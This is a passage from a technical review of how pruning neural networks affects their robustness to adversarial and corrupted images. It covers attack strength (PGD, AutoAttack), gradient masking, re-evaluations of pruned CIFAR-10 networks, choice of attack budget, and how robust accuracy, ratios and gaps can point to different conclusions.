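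That chance is tiny at realistic sizes. If a unit has 100 active inputs and each connection is removed at random with probability 90%, the probability that it loses all 100 is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, and this has to happen to every unit in the layer at once. The theorem is consistent with sparsity being protective, but the improvement it guarantees is negligible. In practice, magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, so it leaves the size of the layer closer to what it was than random deletion would.

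Barsbey and colleagues also list Liao and colleagues (2022) among those who consider sparsity beneficial. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* reported gains after adversarial retraining. Two other studies they discuss found dangers closer to those in their own work. According to Barsbey and colleagues, Savostianova and colleagues (2023) show that building layers from low-rank factors can increase a network's local sensitivity, and Feng and colleagues (2025) found that moderate sparsity can improve robustness while excessive sparsity makes the weight matrices ill-conditioned and the network fragile again. The latter finding is a good reason to test several sparsity levels.

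Ill-conditioning is a matter of proportion. The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and it limits how much more a layer can stretch a perturbation $a$ than the image $x$ it was added to:

$$\frac{\|Wa\|_2/\|a\|_2}{\|Wx\|_2/\|x\|_2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}} .$$

A layer with singular values (1, 1, 1, 0.01) never amplifies its input, yet its condition number is 100. An image lying in the direction with singular value 0.01 shrinks a hundredfold, while a perturbation in another direction keeps its full size. Measuring the operator norm would not reveal this weakness, nor would checking that the weights hadn't grown.

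The condition number ignores the overall size of the weights, and Guo and colleagues assume something different about that size than Barsbey and colleagues do. To see whose assumption fits a pruned network, an experimenter can flatten each filter into a row and record every layer's Frobenius norm, largest row sum, and largest and smallest singular values in the parent network, right after pruning, and again after retraining. If the Frobenius norm drops with pruning and stays low, the setting resembles that of Guo and colleagues. If retraining restores the norm while a few directions come to dominate, the network is in the situation Barsbey and colleagues warn about.

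## Attacking both networks hard enough

Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, because a better attack might have succeeded where the actual one failed:

$$A_{\text{measured}} = A_{\text{true}} + s, \qquad s \ge 0$$

Here $A_{\text{true}}$ is the accuracy under the best possible attack within the budget, and $s$ is the amount by which the actual attack falls short. Subtracting the dense network's score from the pruned network's gives

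$$D_{\text{measured}} = D_{\text{true}} + (s_{\text{pruned}} - s_{\text{dense}}).$$

If an attack overestimates robust accuracy by five points on both networks, the difference between them is still correct, but if it overestimates by five points on the pruned network and two on the dense one, pruning looks three points better than it is.

### From one gradient step to four attacks

FGSM's single step moves every pixel value by the whole budget:

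$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

If the loss were linear in the pixel values, a single step along the sign of the gradient would be the strongest possible attack within an $L_\infty$ budget. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so a direction that increases the loss at the original image may no longer do so by the end of the step.

PGD recalculates the gradient after each of its smaller steps and usually starts from a random point within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits the repeated steps and random starts with making PGD much more effective than FGSM, especially against networks trained to be robust.

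PGD's strength still depends on its settings. Merkle and colleagues used 40 steps, each a thirtieth of the budget. A pixel value needs 60 such steps to cross its full permitted range. If PGD draws its starting points evenly from that range, about a third of the pixel values can't reach the end they are pushed toward in 40 steps, even when the gradient always points the same way. Their attack was therefore probably a little weaker than it could have been, on both dense and pruned networks.

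Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute many overestimates of robustness to standard PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), begins with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step run, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

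Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can make PGD fail when a network is very confident. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. That class gets a probability of about 87%, and PGD can use the gradient to lower it. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it makes the probabilities of the other two classes too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

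Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the class scores $z$ before the network turns them into probabilities:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so scaling all the scores doesn't change the DLR. In the example, it is −0.5 before and after the multiplication. Across 43 networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. The strongest ordinary PGD setting gave 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

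AutoAttack's four attacks are:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with a version of DLR that aims for nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times per image.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, so adding an attack can never raise robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two. They still describe it as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench lists each network's lowest known robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack score because other attacks may produce a lower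 figure.

### Gradient masking and its signs

Zero gradients caused by overconfidence are one form of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the other partially. The gradients had failed for three reasons: operations with no usable gradient, randomness at test time, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Masking can also arise by accident, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out, so even a network that wasn't designed as a defence can have it.

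Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a check for each of them on an adversarially trained network:

| Warning sign | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | 76.81% accuracy under one PGD step, 44.83% under 40 |
| An attack without access to the network beats one with access | 70.13% under PGD examples made on another network, 44.83% under its own |
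| An unlimited budget doesn't defeat the network completely | 0% accuracy |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed | None found among 100,000 points per image |
| A larger budget doesn't help the attacker | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

PGD can be too weak even when none of the five signs appear. This network shows none, but AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 39.43%, 5.4 points below the PGD result.

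*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes another sign of masked gradients, a large drop in accuracy between a reasonable one-step attack and a stronger one. Among networks without masked gradients, FGSM and AutoAttack scores rose and fell together. This check adds little work to a pruning study. If accuracy drops much more from FGSM to AutoAttack for the pruned network than for its parent, the pruned network's gradients are worth examining more closely.

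### Does pruning mask gradients?

Merkle and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks because, they say, gradient masking "is not an issue in the pruning setting". They give no test or citation for this. The claim is partly plausible because setting weights to zero adds no randomness and no operation without a gradient. But pruning usually comes with retraining, which can change the scale of a network's scores, and a change in scale alone can make PGD fail. In their experiments, the most compressed networks went through six extra rounds of ordinary training, which may have made some of them more confident.

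Their published results allow only one of the five checks. For the ResNet18 with individual weights pruned globally, accuracy falls at every listed compression ratio as the PGD budget grows, which is the expected result. They report no one-step attack, gradient-free attack, random sampling or attack with an unlimited budget. Their $L_2$ attack offers some protection against overconfidence because it uses the gaps between class scores, although Croce and Hein warn that extreme scores can cause problems for that kind of loss too.

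Masking in a pruned network can only make it look more robust, so it can't explain the losses that Merkle and colleagues found under heavy pruning, though masking in the dense network could. Masking in the pruned networks could explain some of the small gains under light pruning, and why some heavily pruned networks beat the unpruned one under the $L_2$ attack. Merkle and colleagues call the $L_2$ gains intriguing and ask for further research. Running a gradient-free $L_2$ attack on both networks would be a good start, because the absence of masking is still an assumption.

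### Re-testing pruned networks with AutoAttack

Most of the 26 methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed had no AutoAttack results in their original papers, and three had PGD results from fewer than ten steps. For several methods, the survey compares published PGD scores on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack scores from its own benchmark. On ResNet18, the AutoAttack scores are 1.70 to 6.37 points lower.

The benchmark changed the networks as well as the attack, because it pruned them afresh, sometimes to a different sparsity. The published RADMM score of 47.00% is for a network with 93.75% sparsity, while the benchmark's 43.68% is for one with 90%. Piras and colleagues consider this clear evidence of overestimation, since the benchmark's network, which kept more weights, should have been more robust. But that network may have trained less well. The team also had trouble reproducing the published results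 of two other methods, so a gap of a few points needn't come from AutoAttack.

An earlier re-evaluation comes closer to isolating the attack. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023), in *Samples on Thin Ice*, applied AutoAttack to 12 pruned CIFAR-10 networks. They used HYDRA, the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues, and ATMC, the combined compression method of Gui and colleagues. The "reported" columns below contain scores from the original papers or, where those were missing, from each method's own code. (Two of the gaps printed in the paper don't match its own scores, so the table gives recalculated ones.)

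| Method and network | Reported, 90% sparse | AutoAttack, 90% sparse | Gap | Reported, 95% sparse | AutoAttack, 95% sparse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet34 | 43.78% | 38.20% | 5.58 | 43.24% | 36.30% | 6.94 |
| ATMC, ResNet18 | 41.83% | 36.90% | 4.93 | 42.75% | 35.70% | 7.05 |
| ADMM, ResNet18 | 43.37% | 44.07% | −0.70 | 44.17% | 43.00% | 1.17 |
| ADMM, VGG16 | 43.56% | 40.50% | 3.06 | 43.96% | 38.20% | 5.76 |
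| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 55.20% | 52.80% | 2.40 | 54.20% | 50.90% | 3.30 |
| HYDRA, VGG16 | 49.50% | 46.70% | 2.80 | 48.70% | 45.10% | 3.60 |

The gap is larger at 95% sparsity than at 90% in all six pairs, and the average grows from 3.0 to 4.6 points. In three pairs (ATMC's ResNet18 and both ADMM networks), reported robustness rose slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity, but robustness under AutoAttack fell.

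This deserves less weight if the two columns describe different networks. The paper doesn't say that it used the original networks, and its account of the training suggests that the team trained its own with each method's code. The paper also reports the share of all 10,000 test images that each pruned network classified correctly, which can be compared with the published clean accuracy. For HYDRA, the two figures are within 0.05 points of each other in all four cases, so those are probably the original networks. For ATMC and ADMM, the figures differ by between 0.2 and 2.3 points, so the gaps for these two methods may partly reflect a change of network. All three reversals come from ATMC and ADMM.

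The AutoAttack scores also come from only 1,000 images, which probably explains how one network could do better under AutoAttack than its reported score. (That network's 44.07% isn't even a possible score on 1,000 images, so the entry may contain a slip.)

In the later benchmark, the gap instead shrinks between 90% and 95% sparsity for all three unstructured methods with both figures, from 6.37 to 5.63 points for TwinRep, from 5.74 to 2.93 for RobustBird and from 4.48 to 3.52 for FlyingBird. Because those networks were new, the HYDRA rows are better evidence, and they suggest that PGD falls slightly further short as sparsity rises.

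Neither re-evaluation shows how much PGD overstates the robustness of the dense parents, which also affects how biased the comparison is. HYDRA's own VGG16 results show this for one network. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the parent's score by 3.6 points and the 95%-sparse network's by 3.9. In this case, PGD overstated the robustness of both networks by nearly the same amount, so it barely distorted the comparison between them.

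### Attacks made on the parent

So far, the attacker has had full access to the pruned network, rather than making examples on its parent and hoping they transfer. If an attack could search every permitted perturbation of an image, it would always do at least as well on the pruned network as examples borrowed from the parent, because the borrowed examples are among those it searches. So

$$A_{\text{own attack}} \le A_{\text{transferred attack}}$$

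for a perfect attack. If the measured scores come out the other way round, the attack on the pruned network is falling short, possibly because of masked gradients.

*Samples on Thin Ice* helps explain why transfer can fail. Piras and colleagues measured how far each unaltered image lay from the dense network's decision boundary. After pruning, 3.2% to 6.0% of images went from right to wrong, and 1.1% to 5.0% went from wrong to right. Most of these images lay close to the boundary. For HYDRA's WideResNet at 90% sparsity, there was a 95.5% chance that a randomly chosen image that became wrong was closer to the boundary than a randomly chosen image that stayed right. They conclude that pruning mainly shifts the boundary slightly. An adversarial example that only just crosses the dense network's boundary could therefore land on the correct side of the pruned network's.

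Vora and colleagues used only transferred attacks in their benchmark. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters using three criteria, then fine-tuned the networks. They call the effect of pruning negligible, and most of their scores changed little. For example, the dense ResNet50 scored 7.8% under PGD, and its pruned versions scored between 7.1% and 8.3%.

But most of the attacks were so strong that a difference could hardly have appeared. The PGD budget was 0.3, or about 76/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is more than nine times the usual 8/255. A closely related iterative attack had a budget of 1, which on that scale lets it turn an image into any other. All four dense networks scored below 8% under PGD, which is worse than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. A Carlini–Wagner attack limited to ten iterations was much weaker and left the dense CIFAR-10 networks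 with 67% to 72% accuracy.

Under DeepFool, another attack that looks for small perturbations, the dense networks scored between 37.1% and 40.7%, a middle range that is more useful for comparison. The pruned networks' scores differed from their parents' by −5.4 to +3.5 points, which is small but not obviously negligible. A strange exception under APGD, a heavier attack, was DenseNet121, whose accuracy rose from 4.5% to 18.6% when one criterion was used to remove 10% of its filters, then fell to 3.9% at 20%.

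Their main comparison also favours the pruned networks, because it tests both the dense network and its pruned versions on examples made for the dense one. They avoid this in another experiment by making all the examples on ResNet50 and testing the other architectures on them. Under APGD, the dense DenseNet121 scored 10.4% and its pruned versions scored 5.8% to 6.8%. Pruning lowered MobileNet's score from 13.5% to between 8.7% and 11.1%, while VGG19's showed no consistent change. These scores are again too close to zero to be much use for judging robustness.

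The benchmark shows that filter pruning doesn't reliably protect against adversarial examples made on a public dense network. But nobody attacked the pruned networks directly, so the results can't establish that they are as robust as the original networks.

### Choosing the budget

Merkle and colleagues did attack each pruned network directly, and they chose their attack budgets more carefully. They removed single weights, filters, or kernels (the part of a filter that reads one input channel), chosen by magnitude within each layer, by magnitude across the network, or at random within each layer. They tested these nine pruning methods on four architectures at seven compression ratios from 1 to 64, using three attacks with four budgets each. They report 3,048 data points, though these factors multiply to 3,024.

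Each attack uses a different norm. The Brendel–Bethge attack, used for $L_0$, starts from an image of another class and follows the decision boundary towards the original image. The Carlini–Wagner attack is used for $L_2$, and PGD for $L_\infty$. The table shows accuracy under PGD for a ResNet18 with individual weights pruned across the whole network.

| Budget | Unpruned | Ratio 2 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 | Change at ratio 8 |
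|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125/255 | 74.61% | 75.00% | 74.61% | 72.19% | 0.00 |
| 0.25/255 | 68.52% | 69.53% | 67.89% | 62.66% | −0.63 |
| 0.5/255 | 55.23% | 56.88% | 52.42% | 42.81% | −2.81 |
| 1/255 | 34.77% | 37.73% | 25.78% | 15.78% | −8.99 |

At ratio 8, a researcher who tested only the smallest budget would report that pruning had no effect, while one who tested only the largest would report that it destroyed a quarter of the network's robust accuracy. The other attacks show a similar pattern. The loss grows from 1.5 points when the attacker can change 20 pixels to more than 9 when the limit is 120, and under the $L_2$ attack it grows from about half a point to 7. (The tests used only 256 images, so the smallest differences mean little.)

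Robust accuracy at a budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within $\epsilon$. At a budget of zero, this is clean accuracy. At a large enough budget, it is at or near zero for both networks. An attack that defeats both networks on nearly every image produces a floor effect, and one that defeats neither produces a ceiling effect. In both cases, the networks look equally robust even if one is more robust than the other.

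Merkle and colleagues avoided the extremes by setting the weakest attack to have little effect on the unpruned network and the strongest to fool it on more than half the images. In practice, even the smallest PGD budget lowered the ResNet18's accuracy by about 11 points. At the usual 8/255, eight times their largest budget, these normally trained networks would probably all have scored close to zero, hiding the damage from pruning.

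The same results suggest that an attacker needs a perturbation roughly 17% smaller after pruning at ratio 8. The dense network falls to 34.77% at a budget of 1/255, and by linear interpolation between the last two budgets, the pruned network falls to the same level at about 0.83/255.

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget, so researchers don't have to pick a single budget. Piras and colleagues found that none of the 26 papers they surveyed had published a full curve, though HYDRA's came close with PGD results at several budgets. To draw the curves for their benchmark, they used a smallest-perturbation attack called Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN). They tuned its settings separately for each network on 2,048 images, then attacked the remaining images.

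On CIFAR-10, their curves for the three leading unstructured methods cross. HARP is the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird typically leads in a narrow window around 8/255, and HYDRA leads at larger budgets. Part of HARP's lead at small budgets comes from its higher clean accuracy, which is where its curve starts. At 90% sparsity, HARP's ResNet18 has 83.38% clean accuracy, compared with 80.69% for FlyingBird and 76.74% for HYDRA. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the same networks score 45.40% (HARP), 46.49% (FlyingBird) and 43.34% (HYDRA), so testing at that budget alone would rank HYDRA last and miss its lead at larger budgets.

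Even at 8/255, which method is more robust depends on the sparsity. With 99% of the weights removed, HARP's ResNet18 has 45.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.02% for FlyingBird's. The curves also come from a single attack, which could overestimate robustness by different amounts on different networks. Running AutoAttack at a few budgets on either side of each crossing would show whether the ranking really changes.

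## Reporting robustness in absolute or relative terms

After attacking a dense network and a pruned one, a researcher has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy for each. Studies combine these numbers in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about whether pruning did any harm, as the invented example near the start showed.

### The measures and who needs them

Let $\rho_i$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify image $i$, with $\rho_i = 0$ if the network already gets the image wrong.

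| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | $A_{\text{rob}}$ | What share of all images does the network get right under attack? | An engineer choosing a network to deploy |
| Robustness ratio | $A_{\text{rob}} / A_{\text{clean}}$ | What share of its correct answers survives an attack? | A researcher separating brittleness from general inaccuracy |
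| Robustness gap | $A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{rob}}$ | How many points of accuracy can an attacker remove? | An operator estimating the extra errors under attack |
| Change from the parent | $A_{\text{pruned}} - A_{\text{parent}}$ | How much robust accuracy did compression cost? | An engineer deciding whether to compress |
| Attack success rate | $1 - A_{\text{rob}} / A_{\text{clean}}$ | How often does an attack on a correctly classified image work? | Someone comparing attacks |
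| Mean smallest perturbation | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i$ | How large a change does the attacker need on average? | A researcher with no particular budget in mind |

(Studies of image corruptions have their own measures, such as corruption error and effective robustness.)

The attack success rate counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) define it this way in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, as does *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018). Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give the resulting equation in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*: $A_{\text{rob}} = A_{\text{clean}}(1 - \text{attack success})$. The success rate is therefore 1 minus the robustness ratio, $A_{\text{rob}}/A_{\text{clean}}$.

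Other papers define attack success rate differently. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all images and treats the result as 100% minus robust accuracy. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts every changed prediction, even on images the network already had wrong. For a network with 76.37% clean and 42.93% robust accuracy, the success rate is 43.8% when dividing by correctly classified images only and 57.1% when dividing by all images. The *RobustBlack* definition could give anything from 33.4% to 57.1%, depending on how many wrong predictions change to other wrong predictions.

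The identity also assumes that an attack never turns a wrong prediction into a correct one, which Guo and colleagues state as a condition in one of their theorems. This assumption could fail when the attacker makes the adversarial examples on a different network, such as the parent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only the correctly classified images and counting the rest as wrong.

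Some authors report a compressed network's accuracy as a fraction of the dense network's. In an appendix, Sehwag and colleagues describe training small VGG4 networks from scratch at different sparsities. At 75% sparsity, robust accuracy was 0.74 of the dense network's, and clean accuracy was 0.92. But the clean figure appears to come from networks with ordinary training, so dividing 0.74 by 0.92 wouldn't give the change in any one network's ratio of robust to clean accuracy. Ye and colleagues also found that clean accuracy depends more on network size under adversarial training than under ordinary training, so these figures may exaggerate how much faster robust accuracy falls than clean accuracy.

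The $r_2$ of Guo and colleagues is a mean smallest perturbation. With a perfect attack, this mean equals the area under the robustness curve, because each image contributes to the curve's height until the budget reaches that image's $\rho_i$. Averaging over only the correctly classified images would make it a relative measure, like the ratio.

However, a few images that require large perturbations can raise the mean. Suppose fooling one network takes a perturbation of 1 on nine images and 11 on a tenth, while fooling another takes 1.8 on all ten. The first has the higher mean (2 against 1.8), but at a budget of 1.5 its robust accuracy is 10% and the other network's is 100%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead report the distortion at which the attack succeeds on 90% of images, which would rank the second network higher. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that some papers report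 the success rate at a fixed budget and others the median perturbation, which makes their results hard to compare.

The term "robustness gap" has two meanings. Barsbey and colleagues use one of them, the average loss under attack minus the average loss on clean inputs. Doubling all of a network's class scores can change this difference without changing the class it predicts for any input.

### Three verdicts on one method

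TwinRep's unstructured ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 shows how far the measures can diverge. Piras and colleagues report the two accuracies, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio (calculated) | Gap (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76.37% | 42.93% | 0.562 | 33.4 points |
| 95% | 73.19% | 41.47% | 0.567 | 31.7 points |
| 99% | 64.97% | 36.10% | 0.556 | 28.9 points |

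From 90% to 99% sparsity, robust accuracy falls by 6.83 points, the ratio hardly moves, and the gap improves by 4.6 points. An author could report that heavier pruning harms robustness, leaves it alone or increases it. (TwinRep prunes during training, so the benchmark has no parent to measure a change from.)

The measures lead to different conclusions because they adjust differently for the 11.40-point fall in clean accuracy. Robust accuracy doesn't adjust for it, so any drop counts as harm. The ratio gets worse only if robust accuracy drops by more than 6.41 points (0.562 × 11.40), and the gap gets worse only if it drops by more than 11.40. Robust accuracy dropped by 6.83 points, which is just enough to worsen the ratio but far too little to worsen the gap.

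Ratios and gaps can even favour a network with lower clean and robust accuracy. At 90% sparsity, HARP's ResNet18 beats TwinRep's on both, with 83.38% clean accuracy and 45.40% robust accuracy. Yet TwinRep's has a higher ratio of robust to clean accuracy (0.562 against 0.544) and a smaller gap between them (33.4 points against 38.0). Someone choosing which of the two to deploy would have no reason to prefer TwinRep's at this attack budget.

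### How wrong answers improve the score

For a given network and attack, every test image is robust (classified correctly even under attack), fragile (classified correctly only without the attack) or misclassified even without the attack. The robustness gap is the share of fragile images. If pruning makes the network misclassify a fragile image without the attack, the gap shrinks even though the network has become less accurate and no more robust.

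Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call this share the boundary error and write the error rate under attack as the clean error plus the boundary error. In their extreme example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips as wide as the attacker's budget. A classifier that labels every unaltered input correctly has zero robust accuracy, because an attacker can push any input into a neighboring strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

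The constant classifier has a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1, the best possible score on both. It also has the higher robust accuracy, 50% compared with 0%, so no robustness measure can replace clean accuracy. This also happens with real networks. The MNIST networks that Ye and colleagues failed to train scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked images, so they too have a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1.

The ratio overstates robustness less than the gap does, but it has a related flaw. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and 40 of those are robust. Pruning then makes it misclassify 20 of the 40 fragile ones. Robust accuracy stays at 40%, but the ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.67 even though no image has become harder to attack. Pruning probably has some of this effect in practice, since *Samples on Thin Ice* found that most of the images that pruning turned from right to wrong had been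 close to the decision boundary.

The ratio of robust to clean accuracy is most misleading when clean accuracy is low, because the few images still classified correctly tend to be easy ones. The benchmark of Piras and colleagues includes MAD, a method that deletes the weights it estimates to matter least under attack. Before pruning with MAD, their VGG16 network has 76.06% clean and 40.30% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. After losing 99% of its weights, it has 43.35% clean and 25.90% robust accuracy. The ratio rises from 0.53 to 0.60, even though the pruned network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images.

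### Equal scores on different images

All these measures except the mean smallest perturbation depend only on totals, so two networks can match on every one of them and still behave very differently. In this invented example, R means robust, F fragile and W wrong:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | R | R | R | R | F | F | F | F | W | W |
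| Pruned network | W | W | F | F | F | F | R | R | R | R |

Both networks have 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, so both have a ratio of 0.5 and a gap of 40 points. But no image is robust for both networks, and eight of the ten images change category from one network to the other. If images 1 to 4 are stop signs and the rest are billboards, replacing the dense network with the pruned one would be a serious mistake, and none of these totals would show it.

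### Whether to adjust for clean accuracy

Djilani and colleagues prefer attack success to robust accuracy because, they argue, robust accuracy reflects a model's initial performance as much as its intrinsic robustness. This is the usual argument for adjusting for initial performance, but compression may itself have changed that performance.

Some arithmetic helps to show what is at stake. Write $q$ for the robustness ratio, and mark the values after compression with a prime. The change in robust accuracy then splits exactly into two parts:

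$$A'_{\text{rob}} - A_{\text{rob}} = \underbrace{q\,(A'_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{change in clean accuracy}} + \underbrace{A'_{\text{clean}}\,(q' - q)}_{\text{change in the ratio}}$$

The table applies this to published accuracies. All its entries are calculated, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Change in robust accuracy | From clean accuracy | From the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
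| TwinRep ResNet18, 90% to 99% sparse | −6.83 | −6.41 | −0.42 |
| ResNet18 of Merkle and colleagues, unpruned to ratio 8, PGD at 1/255 | −8.99 | +0.51 | −9.50 |
| MAD VGG16, parent to 99% sparse | −14.40 | −17.33 | +2.93 |

The TwinRep row shows why adjusting can mislead. The same method produced both networks, so the lower clean accuracy is most likely due to the extra sparsity. A paper that published only the ratio would leave out those 6.41 points and make it look as if removing the last few percent of the weights did almost no harm, even though the sparser network fails on more images under attack.

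The ResNet18 of Merkle and colleagues shows why the adjustment is needed. Its loss of robust accuracy is similar to TwinRep's, but its clean accuracy rose slightly, so checking clean accuracy alone would not reveal that the network had become more brittle. Without the adjustment, both rows would look like the same kind of evidence that pruning makes networks easier to fool, even though TwinRep's mostly shows a general decline.

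The adjustment also matters when clean accuracy rises. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* measures robustness as accuracy on adversarial images and stresses that its gains come without a loss of clean accuracy. But if fine-tuning raised clean accuracy, robust accuracy could have risen with it even if the network remained just as sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

However, this split is only arithmetic, and it assumes that the images lost to pruning were as robust as the average correctly classified image. If they were mostly fragile, the clean-accuracy column is too large and the ratio column too favourable, which probably explains the apparent gain of 2.93 points for MAD. Training can also trade one accuracy for the other, as Zhang and colleagues' TRADES method does. A network that gives up clean accuracy to gain robustness raises its ratio by both increasing the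 numerator and reducing the denominator.

Another approach is to compare only networks with similar clean accuracy. *Task dependent Deep LDA pruning of neural networks* (2018) does this, choosing pruned networks about as accurate as the originals and reporting the gap. When clean accuracies are equal, robust accuracy, the ratio and the gap all rank the networks in the same order. But this restricts the study to levels of pruning that reduce clean accuracy only slightly. When Merkle and colleagues removed filters globally, clean accuracy fell from 85.37% to 66.62% at a compression ratio of 16 and to 37.92% at 64, so requiring the same accuracy as the unpruned network would have excluded the most heavily pruned networks.

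### What to publish

For most readers, the overall effect of compression is the more useful main result, so a paper should report robust accuracy and its change from the dense control first, with the ratio beside them. Barsbey and colleagues plot both robust accuracy and the ratio for their fully connected networks and ResNet18s, to show that lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the loss of robustness. The ratio also strengthens the evidence from their vision transformer, which lost clean accuracy as well. It fell from 0.42 without the penalty to 0.13 at the strongest penalty, and general inaccuracy is unlikely to explain such a steep fall.

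Readers can calculate every measure in this section except the smallest perturbations if a study gives clean and robust accuracy for each network, including the parent and any dense controls. Both accuracies should come from the same test images. Readers can't recover either accuracy from a ratio alone or a gap alone. Papers that report attack success should state which images are in the denominator.

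Releasing the outcome for each image would be better still, because it replaces the assumption behind the split with a count. If $n_{RW}$ is the number of images that go from robust to wrong after pruning, and so on, then

$$n\,(A'_{\text{rob}} - A_{\text{rob}}) = -\,n_{RW} - n_{RF} + n_{FR} + n_{WR} .$$

In the ten-image example, each of the four counts is 2, so they cancel. A large $n_{RW}$ suggests general damage, and a large $n_{RF}$ suggests brittleness. Each image needs only two entries per network, for the clean prediction and the result under attack, so the file would be tiny even for 10,000 test images.

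If the study also uses an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, it can report the size found for each image. Readers could then calculate robust accuracy under that attack at budgets the study didn't test. Dong and colleagues build their accuracy curves from such sizes.

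## Testing on corrupted or shifted data

A deployed network is more likely to encounter fog, blur or sensor noise than an attack. Corruption benchmarks test robustness to such conditions with a fixed set of altered images. They don't search for inputs that fool the network, so weak attacks and masked gradients can't inflate the score. The choice of parent network, training and measure can still change whether the compressed network appears less robust, and data augmentation matters more here than in other robustness tests.

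### Corruption error and effective robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the standard test sets, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Both contain ordinary test images altered by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion, each at five levels of severity. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 therefore produce 750,000 altered images.

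Some corruptions are much harder than others. On ImageNet-C, the usual score therefore divides a network's errors by those of a reference network, AlexNet, an early CNN. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}.$$

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). The relative version counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

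$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}})}.$$

Studies that use CIFAR-10-C often report plain average accuracy instead.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a different adjustment in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Among ordinary networks, accuracy on shifted images rises predictably with accuracy on the original test set. They fit a curve $\beta$ to this trend and define effective robustness as whatever a network achieves beyond it:

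$$R_{\text{eff}} = A_{\text{shift}} - \beta(A_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \text{logit}\,\beta(a) = u \,\text{logit}(a) + v,$$

where $\text{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ and the fit supplies $u$ and $v$.

The measures can give conflicting results for the same pruned network. The next table uses ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 from Diffenderfer and colleagues, with the dense network as the reference. The last two columns are calculated from average accuracies rather than separately for each corruption.

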